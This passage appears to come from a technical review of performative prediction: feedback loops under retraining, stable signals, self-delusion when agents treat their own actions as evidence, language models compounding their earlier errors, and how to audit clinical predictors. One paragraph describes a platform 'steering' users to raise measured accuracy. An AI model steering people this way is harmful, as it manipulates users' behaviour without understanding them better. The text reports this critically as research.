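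If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, as it did in some of the credit simulations, but it is not guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which retraining never converges. Their example could describe a hospital where all patients die without a treatment and survive with it, and where everyone with a predicted risk of death of at least 50% is treated. The first predictor learns from untreated patients and predicts a risk of 100%. The hospital treats everybody, everybody survives, and the retrained predictor predicts a risk of 0%. The hospital then treats nobody, everybody dies, and the predicted risk returns to 100%.

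The threshold causes the problem, because moving the score from just below 50% to just above it changes every outcome. Action rules often use thresholds, so this limitation is serious. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the theorem's restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Better algorithms offer limited help. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient solution method.

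Choosing at random among several models avoids this difficulty. Farina and Perdomo's earlier paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), proves that a broad class of standard learning algorithms, including gradient descent, produces a stable mixture of models no matter how people respond. Their newer method needs far fewer deployments for high accuracy, but the number still grows with the number of parameters. They note that a large platform might deploy only a few dozen new models a year.

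A stable mixture can still have terrible consequences. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin each week to choose between a predictor that assigns everyone a 50% risk and one that assigns everyone 49.9%. It then treats everybody in half of the weeks and nobody in the rest. Half of the patients die, all of whom the treatment would have saved. Because 50% is the best single forecast over all the records, retraining has almost nothing to correct.

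### Why a stable model may be a bad one

The bank's score of 14% is also stable, and it is calibrated, since 14% of the applicants default. The bank's records don't show that 10% was possible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, compares stable models to echo chambers for this reason. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated on the data it produces, even within every subgroup, while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest possible loss.

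One might instead look for the model with the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal. Finding it is harder, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform. This goal can also reward manipulation. In an example based on theirs, people of one type take some action with a probability of 60%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. For people of the other type, the forecasts and probabilities are mirrored around 50%. The stable forecast for the first type is 63.3%, and 63.3% of them then act. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 70%, although only 65% then act. This exaggerated forecast is less well calibrated, but it makes people's behaviour more predictable, which lowers the squared error by more than the miscalibration raises it.

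Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of lowering the loss "steering", as opposed to "learning". A platform with enough influence over its users could improve its measured accuracy by steering them, without understanding them any better.

### The stable signal

The convergence theorem covers only weak feedback, but on large platforms a model's influence can be the main cause of what users do. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses retraining when feedback is strong. Suppose cases with features x have an average outcome of s(x) + b(x) · f(x) when the predictor in use gives them the score f(x). The stable signal, s, is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and b is the strength of the feedback. If the outcome is how long people watch a video, s might reflect the video's quality, and b the extra viewing that comes from displaying it more prominently.

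With squared loss and plenty of data, the best prediction is the average outcome. Retraining therefore gives

next score = s(x) + b(x) · current score

If b is between −1 and 1, the scores converge to s / (1 − b). For a single group, this condition is the same as Perdomo and colleagues', because the ratio εβ/γ then equals the absolute value of b.

In this example, two groups both have s = 0.2. The predictor's scores have no effect on the first group's outcomes (b = 0), but each rise of 0.1 in the score raises the second group's outcome by 0.05 (b = 0.5). The first predictor gives both groups a score of 0.3. The last two columns show the same groups with a penalty of 1, which is explained below.

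| Retraining round | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0, with penalty | b = 0.5, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.388 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.133 |

Without the penalty, the loop alone leaves the second group with twice the score of the first, although the stable signal is the same in both. An audit would find both scores calibrated, because 40% of the second group now have the outcome.

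The penalty adds δ · f(x)² to the loss, which pulls scores towards zero. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the purpose is to weaken the feedback. The next score becomes (s + b · current score) / (1 + δ), and the limit is s / (1 + δ − b). With δ = 1, the scores settle at 0.10 and 0.13. The actual outcome rates become 20% and 26.7%, so the difference between them also shrinks.

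Retraining now converges whenever the size of b is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can make it converge even when feedback is very strong. Suppose a video has s = 2 minutes and b = 1.5. Without the penalty, the predicted watch time would start at zero, rise to 2, 5, 9.5 and then 16.25 minutes, and keep growing. With δ = 1, it settles at 4 minutes.

The penalised scores are half the true frequencies, so a threshold meant for probabilities no longer works. Doubling the scores before use would restore calibration but also the full feedback, and the doubled scores would drift back to 0.2 and 0.4. The penalty also helps only if smaller scores lead to weaker actions. If a platform puts the highest-scoring video at the top, halving every score leaves the same video there. Hardt's formula assumes that the outcome changes in proportion to the score (or that a similar rule holds after a suitable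 transformation), which rules out the jumps that thresholds produce.

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives by their stable signal, even if clicks depend 90% on a platform's display and 10% on quality. That holds if b is the same for every item, since all scores are then multiplied by the same factor. Under Hardt's formula, it can fail if b varies. Without a penalty, for example, an item with s = 0.3 and b = 0 settles at 0.3, below an item with s = 0.2 and b = 0.5, which settles at 0.4. A penalty of 1 happens to restore the right order in this case, with scores of 0.15 and 0.13.

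The same reasoning applies to language models that train partly on text from their predecessors, with fresh, high-quality real text as the stable signal. If every new training set is 90% generated and 10% fresh, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks by 10% per round. If developers keep all the old data and add new text in the same proportions, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These calculations assume that each model fits its data perfectly, so they leave out errors from finite samples.

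### Recovering the feedback from two retraining steps

Developers can estimate b from three successive versions of the predictor:

b = (1 + δ) · (third score − second score) / (second score − first score)

In the table's second group without the penalty, b is (0.375 − 0.350) / (0.350 − 0.300) = 0.5, so the stable signal is 0.350 − 0.5 × 0.300 = 0.2. In the first group, b is 0 / (−0.1) = 0. The penalised scores give the same values of b. A developer can therefore calculate where the unpenalised scores would settle without waiting for retraining to converge. This is useful because Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence can eliminate meaningful stable points.

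The estimate divides one small difference by another, so it needs a lot of data. If each round had 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes from the second group, the standard error of b would be about 0.14. A larger initial change in the scores would reduce the standard error.

The method also assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. Suppose s rises from 0.2 to 0.225 in both groups after the first retraining, perhaps because of an economic downturn. The first group's scores are then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.225, and the formula gives b = −0.25, as if the predictions were partly self-defeating. The second group's scores are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, and the formula gives b = 1, a strength at which no stable score exists. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates b when s or b varies over time.

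Retraining copes better with drift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) splits the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that drifts for outside reasons. It shows that retraining keeps up with slow outside changes but does badly when they are rapid and unpredictable. The outside part can even help, because it dilutes the feedback. If only half of the data respond to the model, the ratio that has to stay below 1 is halved. To tell feedback from drift, developers need cases from the same period that were not acted on, such as those in a randomised holdout.

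Missing outcomes are another problem. Hardt's analysis allows the predictor to change how often each kind of case appears in the data, but requires that every kind still appear. A bank that rejects every applicant of a certain kind violates this condition, and retraining cannot reveal how many of those applicants would have repaid.

A stable signal also need not be causal. In Hardt's analysis, "stable" means only that the signal does not depend on the predictor. If a hospital uses portable X-ray machines for its sickest patients regardless of the predictor's scores, the link between those machines and pneumonia is part of s, and retraining will preserve it. The same is true of the lower medical spending on Black patients, to the extent that it predates the predictor. Separating s from b shows how much of a pattern the predictor has added, but it does not remove shortcuts that were already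 in the records.

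## Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

A model's actions can affect its later inputs even if its weights stay fixed. A chatbot predicts each reply from a text that includes its earlier replies, and a robot's movements change what its camera records next. If the model learned from people who knew facts it can't observe, it can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence of those facts, an error researchers call self-delusion.

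### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest example. A prize is in one of two boxes, with equal probability, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

As a forecast of the expert's games, the model is perfect. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there. With Θ for the box that holds the prize and A for the box opened, Bayes' rule gives

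P(Θ = 1 given A = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The halves are the chances that the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. The model therefore correctly predicts the prize with certainty.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It can't see where the prize is, so the best it can do to imitate the expert is to pick each box half the time. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, the same calculation applies, and it again predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picks, even though it will find the frog half the time.

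The correct calculation uses do(A = 1), because the choice no longer depends on where the prize is. The model picks box 1 with a probability of ½ in either case:

P(Θ = 1 given do(A = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

P(prize given do(A = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The confounder is the location of the prize, which the expert knew and the records omit. It determined both which box the expert opened and what was inside, so in the records every opened box contains a prize, although opening a box doesn't put one there. If the model were also given the location, the two calculations would agree.

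The sepsis score, which rises when a doctor orders antibiotics, has the same weakness. If a hospital let software order antibiotics whenever the score passed a threshold, and that order counted as an input to the score, the order would raise the score even though nobody had learned anything new about the patient.

### Counting actions as interventions

The remedy is to count the model's past actions as interventions and only their results as evidence. Ortega and colleagues show the difference with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The table shows the probability a model gives to one machine being the best after it has played that machine and won nothing (calculated from these figures):

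| Plays without a win | Own choices count as evidence | Own choices count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

In the middle column, each loss doubles the odds that the machine played is the best one, because a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine but the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. In one of the researchers' simulated runs, the model played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled mostly on a bad machine in another run and happened to settle on the best in a third. When its choices were counted as interventions, the model tried several machines in all three runs and came to favour the best one.

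The remedy requires knowledge of the causal structure, which the records alone don't provide. Suppose an expert opens a box at random and a host then puts the prize in it. The records would look the same as before, with a prize in every opened box. But now opening a box causes the prize to be there, so a probability of 1 would be right for the model's own choices too.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, counterfactual teaching, that builds the distinction into the model. Each training game has four steps:

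1. The trainer draws the hidden state, such as the location of the prize, and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model predicts the expert's action, draws its own action from that prediction, and carries it out.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the model incurs a log loss on its prediction of that action.
4. The environment responds to the model's action, and the model incurs the usual log loss on its prediction of the response.

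The error signal in step 3 is counterfactual because the expert's action never takes place. The method works because the model sampled every action in its training history without seeing the hidden state. These actions carry no information about that state, so a model that treats them as evidence has a higher loss. In the game with the boxes, half of the boxes the model opens contain a frog, and its prediction settles at ½.

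This requires an expert who can see the hidden state and comment throughout training. Recordings can't replace the expert. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't show it either, because it comes from a game where the prize was in box 2. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem. A chatbot's training would also have to separate its own words from the user's, since the same sentence can be evidence when the user writes it but not when the model does.

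### Further training on the model's own actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that the expert isn't needed to correct the delusion. If the model opens boxes at random and trains on the results, half of the new records show a frog. Because no hidden knowledge influenced these choices, conditioning on an action gives the same answer as intervening, and the delusion disappears.

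One experiment tested whether an agent treats its own actions as evidence, using a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches match a secret code. A player flips one switch per turn. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the whole code and flipped only the switches that were wrong. It could learn the first ten positions but had to guess the rest. Because the experts' flips had always been right, it predicted that its own guesses would open the lock.

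The researchers measured the delusion as the divergence between the predicted and true probabilities of success. Training on the model's own games, with failures marked as failures, lowered this divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the lock about as often after this training (17.1% of the time) as before (16.3%), so the training mainly made its predictions of success more accurate. A model that had learned only from random play almost never succeeded, which suggests that starting with the experts' games helped. The formal argument covers only a hidden state that matters for a single step, and the experiment did not involve language models.

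Training on its own actions corrects the padlock model because the new records show that its guesses failed. Retraining on such data entrenched the bank's mistaken score because the higher interest rate made the prediction come true. Records can also lack any response from the world. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text enters a web corpus and a later model learns from it as ordinary text, training will only confirm the first model's delusions.

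Douglas and colleagues describe a related error in which the hidden factor is the player's own future skill. In a game of three rounds, a player picks diamonds or hearts in each round. Three diamonds always win, a first card of hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Random players who start with diamonds win a quarter of the time, so a third of all winners started that way. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time, even though it would play the next two rounds perfectly. Each retraining on the model's own winning games doubles its odds of starting with diamonds, so the share of games it starts that way rises to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths.

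### The brake light

Causal confusion in imitation learning is easy to mistake for self-delusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from recordings of a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is on in nearly all the braking frames, and the first model learns to brake when it sees the light. When that model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it may not stop for a pedestrian. The second model drives well despite having less information, because it had to learn to react to pedestrians.

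The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the driver and the model have the same information here. The light is a shortcut, and a model that used the view of the road instead could imitate the driver just as well. But in the game with the boxes, the model has no better feature to use. It draws the wrong inference from its own choice, and a perfect fit to the records wouldn't prevent this.

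De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which a model that received its own recent path predicted the expert's behavior better than a model that did not. But it drove only 54% as far as the other model and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes experiments to find out which features the expert responds to. The researchers first train a single network with random subsets of the features hidden, so that it can imitate the expert using any subset. With 30 features there are over a billion subsets, too many to try, so they let the network act with a few dozen and use the total rewards to estimate how much each feature helps or hurts. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the actions chosen using different subsets disagree most.

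In two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right features and recover most of the lost performance. Trial runs also helped in three Atari games, but asking the expert did not. The method needs features that separate causes from distractions, which are hard to get from camera images. The researchers added the misleading feature themselves in all these tests.

Developers can hide an input they suspect of carrying a spurious correlation, but the model may then rely on another input in its place. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that a drone's flight model copied its last speed command. When the researchers withheld that command, the model relied on the measured speed instead.

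Hiding the input worked better for Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They train a small module to correct a large robot model by imitating an operator who sometimes takes over. The module learns to predict the difference between the operator's movement and the large model's. If it also receives the large model's movement as an input, it can subtract that movement exactly. The researchers prove that learning the correction then has the same solution as learning the operator's whole movement from scratch, which wastes what the large model has learned. Without that input, and with two hours of human data, success in plugging in a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. Guo and colleagues, who regard the problem as unsolved, note that other researchers attribute such failures to covariate shift, in which the model gets into situations the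 expert's recordings don't cover.

### Language models and their own mistakes

People who write text usually know things the text doesn't mention. Someone who writes that Maxwell is the author of a paper has probably seen the title page. In an example by Douglas and colleagues, a language model that is unsure of the author guesses Maxwell, then treats its own sentence as evidence and continues as if Maxwell were the author. Mistakes can mislead a model in another way. A page with several wrong sums probably comes from somebody who is bad at arithmetic, so an accurate predictor of text should expect the next sum to be wrong too.

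Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. They then replaced the models' earlier answers, making a chosen share of them wrong. Large models that answer without reasoning first, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Larger models were more accurate after a long history, but size did not reduce the effect of earlier errors.

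*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems about shapes after showing them a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply and 39% when the user suggested it. The models treated the two alike, although only the user's suggestion could add information. This result fits self-delusion, which Ortega and colleagues would expect from a model that doesn't separate its actions from its observations, but a model that simply copies any answer it sees would do the same.

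The copying was clearest in seven small open models, which answered difficult science questions with four options. If they chose among the three wrong options at random, a third of their errors would match the planted wrong answer. After ten planted repetitions of that answer, between 75% and 99% of their errors matched it. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) also found that models stuck to their earlier replies about equally whether these were good or bad.

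Telling a model to disregard its earlier answers doesn't seem to help. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of questions about videos, one model's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7% when it was told to ignore them. Deleting the answers but keeping the clues worked about as well on three models as telling them which answers were wrong, and much better on a fourth. Deletion is close to the do(a) calculation because it removes the model's guesses and keeps the information that came from outside. It is less suitable for an agent that needs to know what it did in order to interpret the result.

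In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) periodically deleted all but the most recent turns from the agent's history. Across eight tasks, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 64.6 with the full history to 71.1, and two smaller models gained more. Deleting turns also removes the observations in them, so the method suits tasks where old observations matter little.

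Training can also help. Nam and colleagues gave small models histories with planted errors and rewarded them for correct answers. This resembles counterfactual teaching because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the model apparently said before. When given such histories, these models were on average 43% more accurate than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did not reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

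### Whether reasoning models still do it

Models that reason before answering are less affected by earlier errors in some tests. In Sinha and colleagues' test, the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software had removed their reasoning from earlier turns. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), errors inserted into a model's reasoning about mathematics clearly hurt every model except the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

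Results are less favourable on open-ended tasks. *Query Your Way Out* (2026) tested whether models could identify a hidden concept over several rounds. R1, GPT-OSS-120B and a large Qwen3 reasoning model often settled early on one candidate and recovered poorly when it was wrong. One possible reason is that a model can recompute a sum from the original numbers, but in a search its early guesses determine which evidence it collects. This comes from reading the models' reasoning, not from a controlled comparison.

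Reasoning is also text that the model wrote itself, so an error there can affect what follows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a sentence to a model's reasoning, asserting that its second choice of move was correct. They then made the model choose immediately, so it had no chance to reconsider. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 70%, it switched to the second every time. At 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases.

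How often agents recover in longer tasks depends on what researchers count:

- *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) planted errors in scientific tasks. When the effects spread beyond the first affected turn, 82.9% of them lasted to the end.
- *MASIF* (2026) looked at errors that arose naturally in teams of agents. Agents corrected 20.3% themselves and carried 17.6% forward unresolved, while most of the others were trivial or the team worked around them.
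- *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 36.9% of successful runs, so an early mistake need not ruin the result.

These studies don't isolate self-delusion, because an agent can also fail to recover from an error for lack of knowledge or skill. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% involved something like repeating earlier errors, though they acknowledge such judgements are subjective.

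The evidence therefore supports only the claim that some reasoning models can ignore wrong answers in their history when they can work out the right one afresh, not that reasoning solves the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have resisted the planted answers better if Nam and colleagues had allowed it more than 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Neither they nor Sinha and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2026.

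Agents sometimes fail even when they have evidence against their error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of several systems, including Magentic-One, in which a team of agents shares a task. In 90% of Magentic-One's failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it. Typically, one agent wrote a mistaken belief in its notes and passed it to another agent, which acted on it. The second agent had even less reason to treat the belief as a guess, since it arrived as a message from outside.

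## Auditing a system whose actions change its inputs

Suppose a hospital's predictor flags 1,000 patients and correctly estimates that each has a 30% risk of a serious complication if untreated. Doctors respond to the alerts by treating 800 of the patients, which lowers their risk to 10%. The other 200 still have a 30% risk. The hospital then records 80 complications among the treated patients and 60 among the untreated, so the observed rate is 14%.

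Ordinary monitoring compares the predicted 30% with the observed 14% and makes a sound predictor look badly wrong. If engineers retrain it on these records, similar patients will get a score of about 14%. With an alert threshold of 20%, these patients would no longer trigger alerts, so they would not get the care that kept the rate low.

The AUROC can mislead in the same way. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) takes a published model with an AUROC of 0.86 and simulates doctors who treat flagged patients they would otherwise have left untreated. The measured AUROC fell further when the doctors did this more often and when the treatment worked better. The model had not changed, but its AUROC fell as low as 0.24, far below 0.5, because the patients with the highest scores had become the safest.

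An audit that avoids this error has six steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram of how the score can affect the outcome and the records.
2. Choose the quantity to estimate.
3. Log scores, actions and overrides.
4. Choose a source of data that can reveal the quantity.
5. Monitor it over time.
6. Fix in advance which results trigger a change, and what the change will be.

### The diagram and the quantity

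A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the example, arrows run from the patient's recorded features to the score, from the score to treatment, and from treatment to the complication. The doctor's own impression of the patient's health, which may not be in the record, also has arrows to treatment and to the complication. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the effect doesn't exist, so doctors and engineers can use the diagram to dispute specific assumptions.

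Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, list less obvious causal links for a predictor of unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days. Doctors may consult it only for difficult cases. Insurers may change what they pay for patients with high scores. Emergency staff may also be more willing to admit a patient it previously flagged, so the score would help cause the readmission it predicted.

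The diagram helps separate three quantities that people easily confuse. The first is the untreated (baseline) risk, which is 30% in the example. The second is the risk under usual care, without alerts. If doctors would have treated 300 of the 1,000 patients anyway, this risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%. The third is the effect of the alerts, which lower the complication rate from 24% to 14%, a drop of 10 percentage points.

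Most predictors learn to estimate risk under usual care, so an auditor who checked one against the untreated risk would wrongly conclude that it underestimates risk. The system's effect on outcomes matters most to patients, but it doesn't measure the predictor alone. As Ansari and colleagues point out, outcomes may fail to improve because doctors ignore the alerts or have no effective treatment, and they may improve because of the season. Most audits therefore need to measure both the predictor's accuracy and the system's effect on outcomes.

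### What to log

For each case, the log should contain the inputs as they were when the system computed the score, the score, the version of the predictor and the threshold. It should also show whether and when somebody saw the alert, what they did next, and their reason if they overrode it. Without knowing when somebody saw the alert, an auditor can't distinguish treatment that it prompted from treatment already under way. The log should also include cases below the threshold, because the auditor may be able to compare them with the cases that triggered alerts.

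Logged inputs can reveal some faults before any outcomes arrive. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a predictor that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In March 2023, a change of test kit began to shift readings for LDH, an enzyme measured in blood. Clalit detected the shift by monitoring the inputs. The shift seems to have done little harm because LDH had little influence on the score, but the same change in a more important input could have distorted the ranking.

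### What untreated patients can reveal

The simplest source of data is the 200 flagged patients whom nobody treated. About 60 of them have the complication, which matches the true rate of 30%. With so few patients, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

This works only if the doctors' choice of whom to treat was unrelated to risk among patients with the same score. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients look ill and have an untreated risk of 40%, while the rest look well and have a risk of 20%. Doctors treat 480 of the 500 who look ill and 320 of the 500 who look well. That leaves 20 untreated patients who look ill and 180 who look well. They have 8 + 36 = 44 complications, a rate of 22%, so the predictor again seems to overestimate risk.

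Propensity weighting can correct this if somebody recorded how ill the patients looked. A propensity is the chance that a patient with given features receives the treatment. Each untreated patient who looks ill stands for 500 / 20 = 25 patients, and each one who looks well stands for 500 / 180 = 2.8. The weighted rate is 30%, but half of the estimate comes from only 20 people, so the margin of error grows to about 11 points. If doctors had treated everyone who looked ill, weighting could not recover the rate. Feng and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely as predictors get more accurate.

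Ansari and colleagues propose adding back the complications that the alerts prevented. In the example, the alerts led to 500 extra treatments, each lowering the patient's risk by 20 percentage points, so they prevented 100 complications. Adding these to the recorded 140 gives 240, or 24%, which is the risk under usual care. The method needs a good estimate of the treatment effect. If the hospital estimated the reduction at only 15 points, it would calculate a risk of 21.5%.

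The error shrinks when the alerts add few treatments. Ansari and colleagues argue that it nearly vanishes in settings such as a full intensive care unit, where alerts can change who gets a bed but not how many people do. Their argument requires the estimated effect to be equally wrong for the patients treated before and after the launch, which is doubtful when the alerts are meant to select different patients. The method also assumes that the predictor influences doctors only through its alerts. A doctor who treats less because the absence of an alert is reassuring would violate this assumption.

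### Silent runs, holdouts and trials

The other sources of data differ mainly in who decides which patients' doctors see the score:

| Source | Main assumption | Cost | Ethical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Patients and care stay the same after launch | Low, but delays the launch | Staff don't see warnings that might be right |
| Propensity weighting | Records contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome | Low, but needs detailed records | Little, unless a wrong result misleads the hospital |
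| Randomised holdout | Staff don't learn the hidden scores in other ways | Moderate and continuing | Some patients go without a useful alert |
| Full trial | Patients in the trial resemble later ones | High, and slow | As for a holdout, with a larger share of patients |

In a silent run, the system computes scores from live data but shows them to nobody. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends silent runs for checking delays, missing data and performance at each stage of care. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't change the outcomes, but the run also can't show whether alerts would help or how much unnecessary work they would cause. Its results also go out of date, and once the alerts are live, a hospital can't repeat the run without switching them off.

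A randomised holdout is a small, permanent silent run. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. A score refitted to all the women would therefore underestimate the danger for those who most need aspirin. In the holdout, doctors would treat women according to best practice without seeing a score, and engineers would refit the score using only those women's data. Women who received a score but no aspirin can't replace the holdout, because their doctors chose not to treat them.

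A holdout measures the risk under usual care because its patients still receive ordinary treatment. If the hospital in the example hid the alerts for a random 200 of the 1,000 flagged patients, it would expect a rate of 24% among them, again with a margin of about 6 points. Comparing this rate with the 14% among the other 800 shows the effect of the alerts.

### The objection to withholding alerts

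In the example, the 200 patients in the holdout would have 48 complications instead of 28. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a system, it becomes part of the standard of care, and patients without it may be at risk or receive less than their fair share of attention.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that going without a holdout is often unethical, because the alternatives spread errors over everybody. In the example, retraining on all the records would end the alerts for such patients, leading to 100 complications in every 1,000. The researchers prove that with a holdout of suitable size, the total cost grows at most in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. With eight times as many patients, the total cost would be at most about four times as high, or half as high per patient. The cost of any method with a lasting bias, however small, grows in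 proportion to N, so such a method eventually does worse.

The proof assumes that risks keep drifting and that a more accurate score leads directly to better outcomes. It also concerns large populations, so a hospital with a few hundred flagged patients a year might do better with a slightly biased correction than with a holdout too small to be informative.

If a hospital can't start an alert system on every ward at once, it can introduce the system ward by ward in random order. The wards still waiting then provide a comparison over the same weeks, and nobody loses an alert they would otherwise have had. However, the comparison ends when the last ward joins, and if there are only a few wards, they may differ considerably by chance.

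The hospital could also withhold alerts at random only for patients near the threshold. If it has chosen the threshold well, the benefit of an alert there is about equal to the trouble it causes, so withholding one does little net harm. Kentucky's unemployment programme similarly drew lots among claimants with the same score. The drawback is that patients near the threshold may respond differently from those with the highest scores.

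A hospital can also estimate the effect of treatment without withholding any alerts, using a regression discontinuity design. This compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who are nearly the same except that they don't trigger an alert. Suppose the share of patients treated jumps from 30% to 80% at the threshold, and the complication rate drops from 24% to 14%. If the alert affects outcomes only through treatment, then treatment lowers the complication rate by 10 / 0.5 = 20 percentage points.

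The standard version of the design assumes a fixed predictor and threshold. If the hospital updates either, earlier patients' results affect which later patients get an alert. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*. They compute the score each patient would have had under other versions, then compare patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. They simulated a heart disease programme that had room for 30% of patients and raised its threshold from 10% to about 18% as it adapted. They estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 points at the threshold, close to the true 24.7. So far the evidence comes only from simulations, and the method works only if the hospital has kept the old versions of its predictor and threshold.

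### How many cases a test needs

Before withholding anything, an auditor should check that the test can succeed. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study the simplest test of whether predictions change outcomes, which is to assign the predictions at random and compare the results. They derive the number of cases needed in each group:

N = 3.84 · (2S − S²) / (2D²)

S is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, D is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the cut-off for statistical significance at the 5% level. With rates of 14% and 24%, N is 118. That is too few for a reliable test, because the expected result only just reaches the cut-off, and chance will push the actual result below it about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the hospital would need about 240 patients per group.

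The number of cases needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks. The formula requires about 9,500 cases per group to distinguish 14% from 15%. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects that are too small for the available sample "regions of indistinguishability". They found an example in data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed its recommendations at random. For men, a recommendation's position affected clicks in the full data, but only 52% of samples of 100,000 showed this.

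The test can also miss effects that cancel out, such as an alert that helps one group of patients and harms another. It also assigns predictions at random, which in a hospital would cause both false alarms and missed alarms. The researchers suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a predictor if such tests are too costly or unethical and no other method can reveal the effect.

### Monitoring over time

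A single check can't show when a predictor begins to fail, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A hospital that tests a sound predictor every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Cumulative-sum monitoring (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control, limits this chance over the whole monitoring period.

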